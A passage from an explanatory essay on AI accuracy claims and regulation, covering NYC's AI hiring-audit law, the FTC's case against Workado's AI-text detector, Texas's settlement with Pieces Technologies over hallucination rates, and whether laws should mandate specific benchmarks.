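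The law lets auditors use "test data" when there is too little data on real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit revealed nothing about the software. Over half of the audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's own definition. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Yet one vendor told the public that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

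The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17. The city received only two complaints in two years, and when the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to complain, three reached the right office.

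Complaints were a weak basis for enforcing Local Law 144, because candidates can hardly complain about software they don't know about. A better metric would have helped a little, but the law also needed a clear rule about who was covered, a public register of audits, and officials who could recognize a bad audit.

### Two cases over accuracy claims

Regulators can also act against a misleading score under ordinary consumer law. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, an Arizona company that charged up to $49 a month for a tool to detect AI-written text. Workado advertised that the tool could tell human from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy.

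The 98.3% came from a real test. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it did very well on other academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published their best accuracy on non-academic text, which was 74.5%. Workado did no tests of its own, and it told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

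The FTC's own description of the results also needs care. Its complaint states that the model detected 53.2% of AI-written text in the non-academic tests. The FTC's press release called 53% the "accuracy rate" and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But accuracy also counts how often the tool correctly clears human writing. If both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the share of human texts that it cleared, $h$, must satisfy

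$$\frac{0.532 + h}{2} = 0.745,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.96$. A coin toss would have cleared only half of them. The tool missed nearly half of the AI text but would rarely have accused a human writer. This doesn't excuse the 98.3%, but a student facing an accusation of cheating would care a lot about the difference.

Workado agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The company can't make claims about how well its detectors work without reliable evidence, which must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). It also has to keep that evidence, describe it on its website, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years. Workado paid no fine for the original claim, but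 each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

The timeliness requirement is useful because a test of last year's detector may be a poor guide to performance on text from this year's models. It is less clear what else counts as reliable evidence. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises companies that the standards are still developing but will probably require information about how a model was trained and tested.

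The other case is closer to the triage assistant. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is something false that the model made up. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's announcement of a settlement (2024).

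Pieces itself had developed the metrics behind this claim. The attorney general's investigation concluded that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, but the announcement doesn't explain how Pieces tested its software or give a corrected rate.

It would take a very large test to support such a claim. If the true rate is $p$ per summary, the chance of finding no severe hallucinations in $n$ independent summaries is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

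$$(1 - 0.00001)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \text{about } 300{,}000.$$

Someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A company could use another model to do the checking, but would then need to know how many hallucinations that model misses. The result also depends on what counts as "severe" and whether the rate is per summary, per sentence or per patient.

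Under the five-year settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. If it advertises a metric, it has to explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the claim, so the public still doesn't know the true rate.

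The evidence against Workado was much stronger, because anyone could read the students' results. Both cases came after customers had bought the product. A regulator can use this kind of law to stop a false claim, but the law is of little use against a company that makes no claim about accuracy.

### Whether a rule should name a benchmark

A law could avoid much of this trouble by requiring every company to take the same test. Hospitals could then compare vendors directly, and an inspector could rerun the test to catch a false score. The test would also be cheap. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers see benchmarks as quick and inexpensive enough to run throughout a model's development. In New York, which had no such requirement, employers published audits that differed in their data, format and even arithmetic, and researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and comparing them.

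But companies have an obvious reason to game a test that decides whether they may sell a product. They tested dozens of private model versions to climb Chatbot Arena's rankings, even though those rankings had no legal force. Any mistake in the test would become a mistake in the law. If a rule against biased AI had relied on BBQ accuracy, for example, companies could have improved their results partly by making models better at reasoning.

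Benchmarks also go out of date faster than laws. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after less than five months, while the EU postponed its rules for hiring and triage by 16 months. Benchmarks also vary in quality, so Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief based on the BetterBench review, advises policymakers to encourage developers, companies and other organisations to be clear about benchmark quality when running or relying on evaluations.

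A sensible compromise is for the law to require the test and for a regulator to choose it, check it and replace it when necessary. The regulator could also keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a programme called AITE in 2026 to evaluate models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with large models that handle both images and text. Using unseen data makes it harder to train on the answers, but somebody outside the programme should still be able to check the questions, as with companies' private benchmarks.

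Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress that would give the government a much larger role in testing AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up official evaluations of the most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
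- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

As of December 4, 2026, none of them was law. The SAFE AI Act would remove one weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, because a company couldn't dismiss government evaluators. Those evaluators would still have to decide what to test and what result should stop a release. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and by then many of the benchmarks evaluators might choose today would probably be obsolete.
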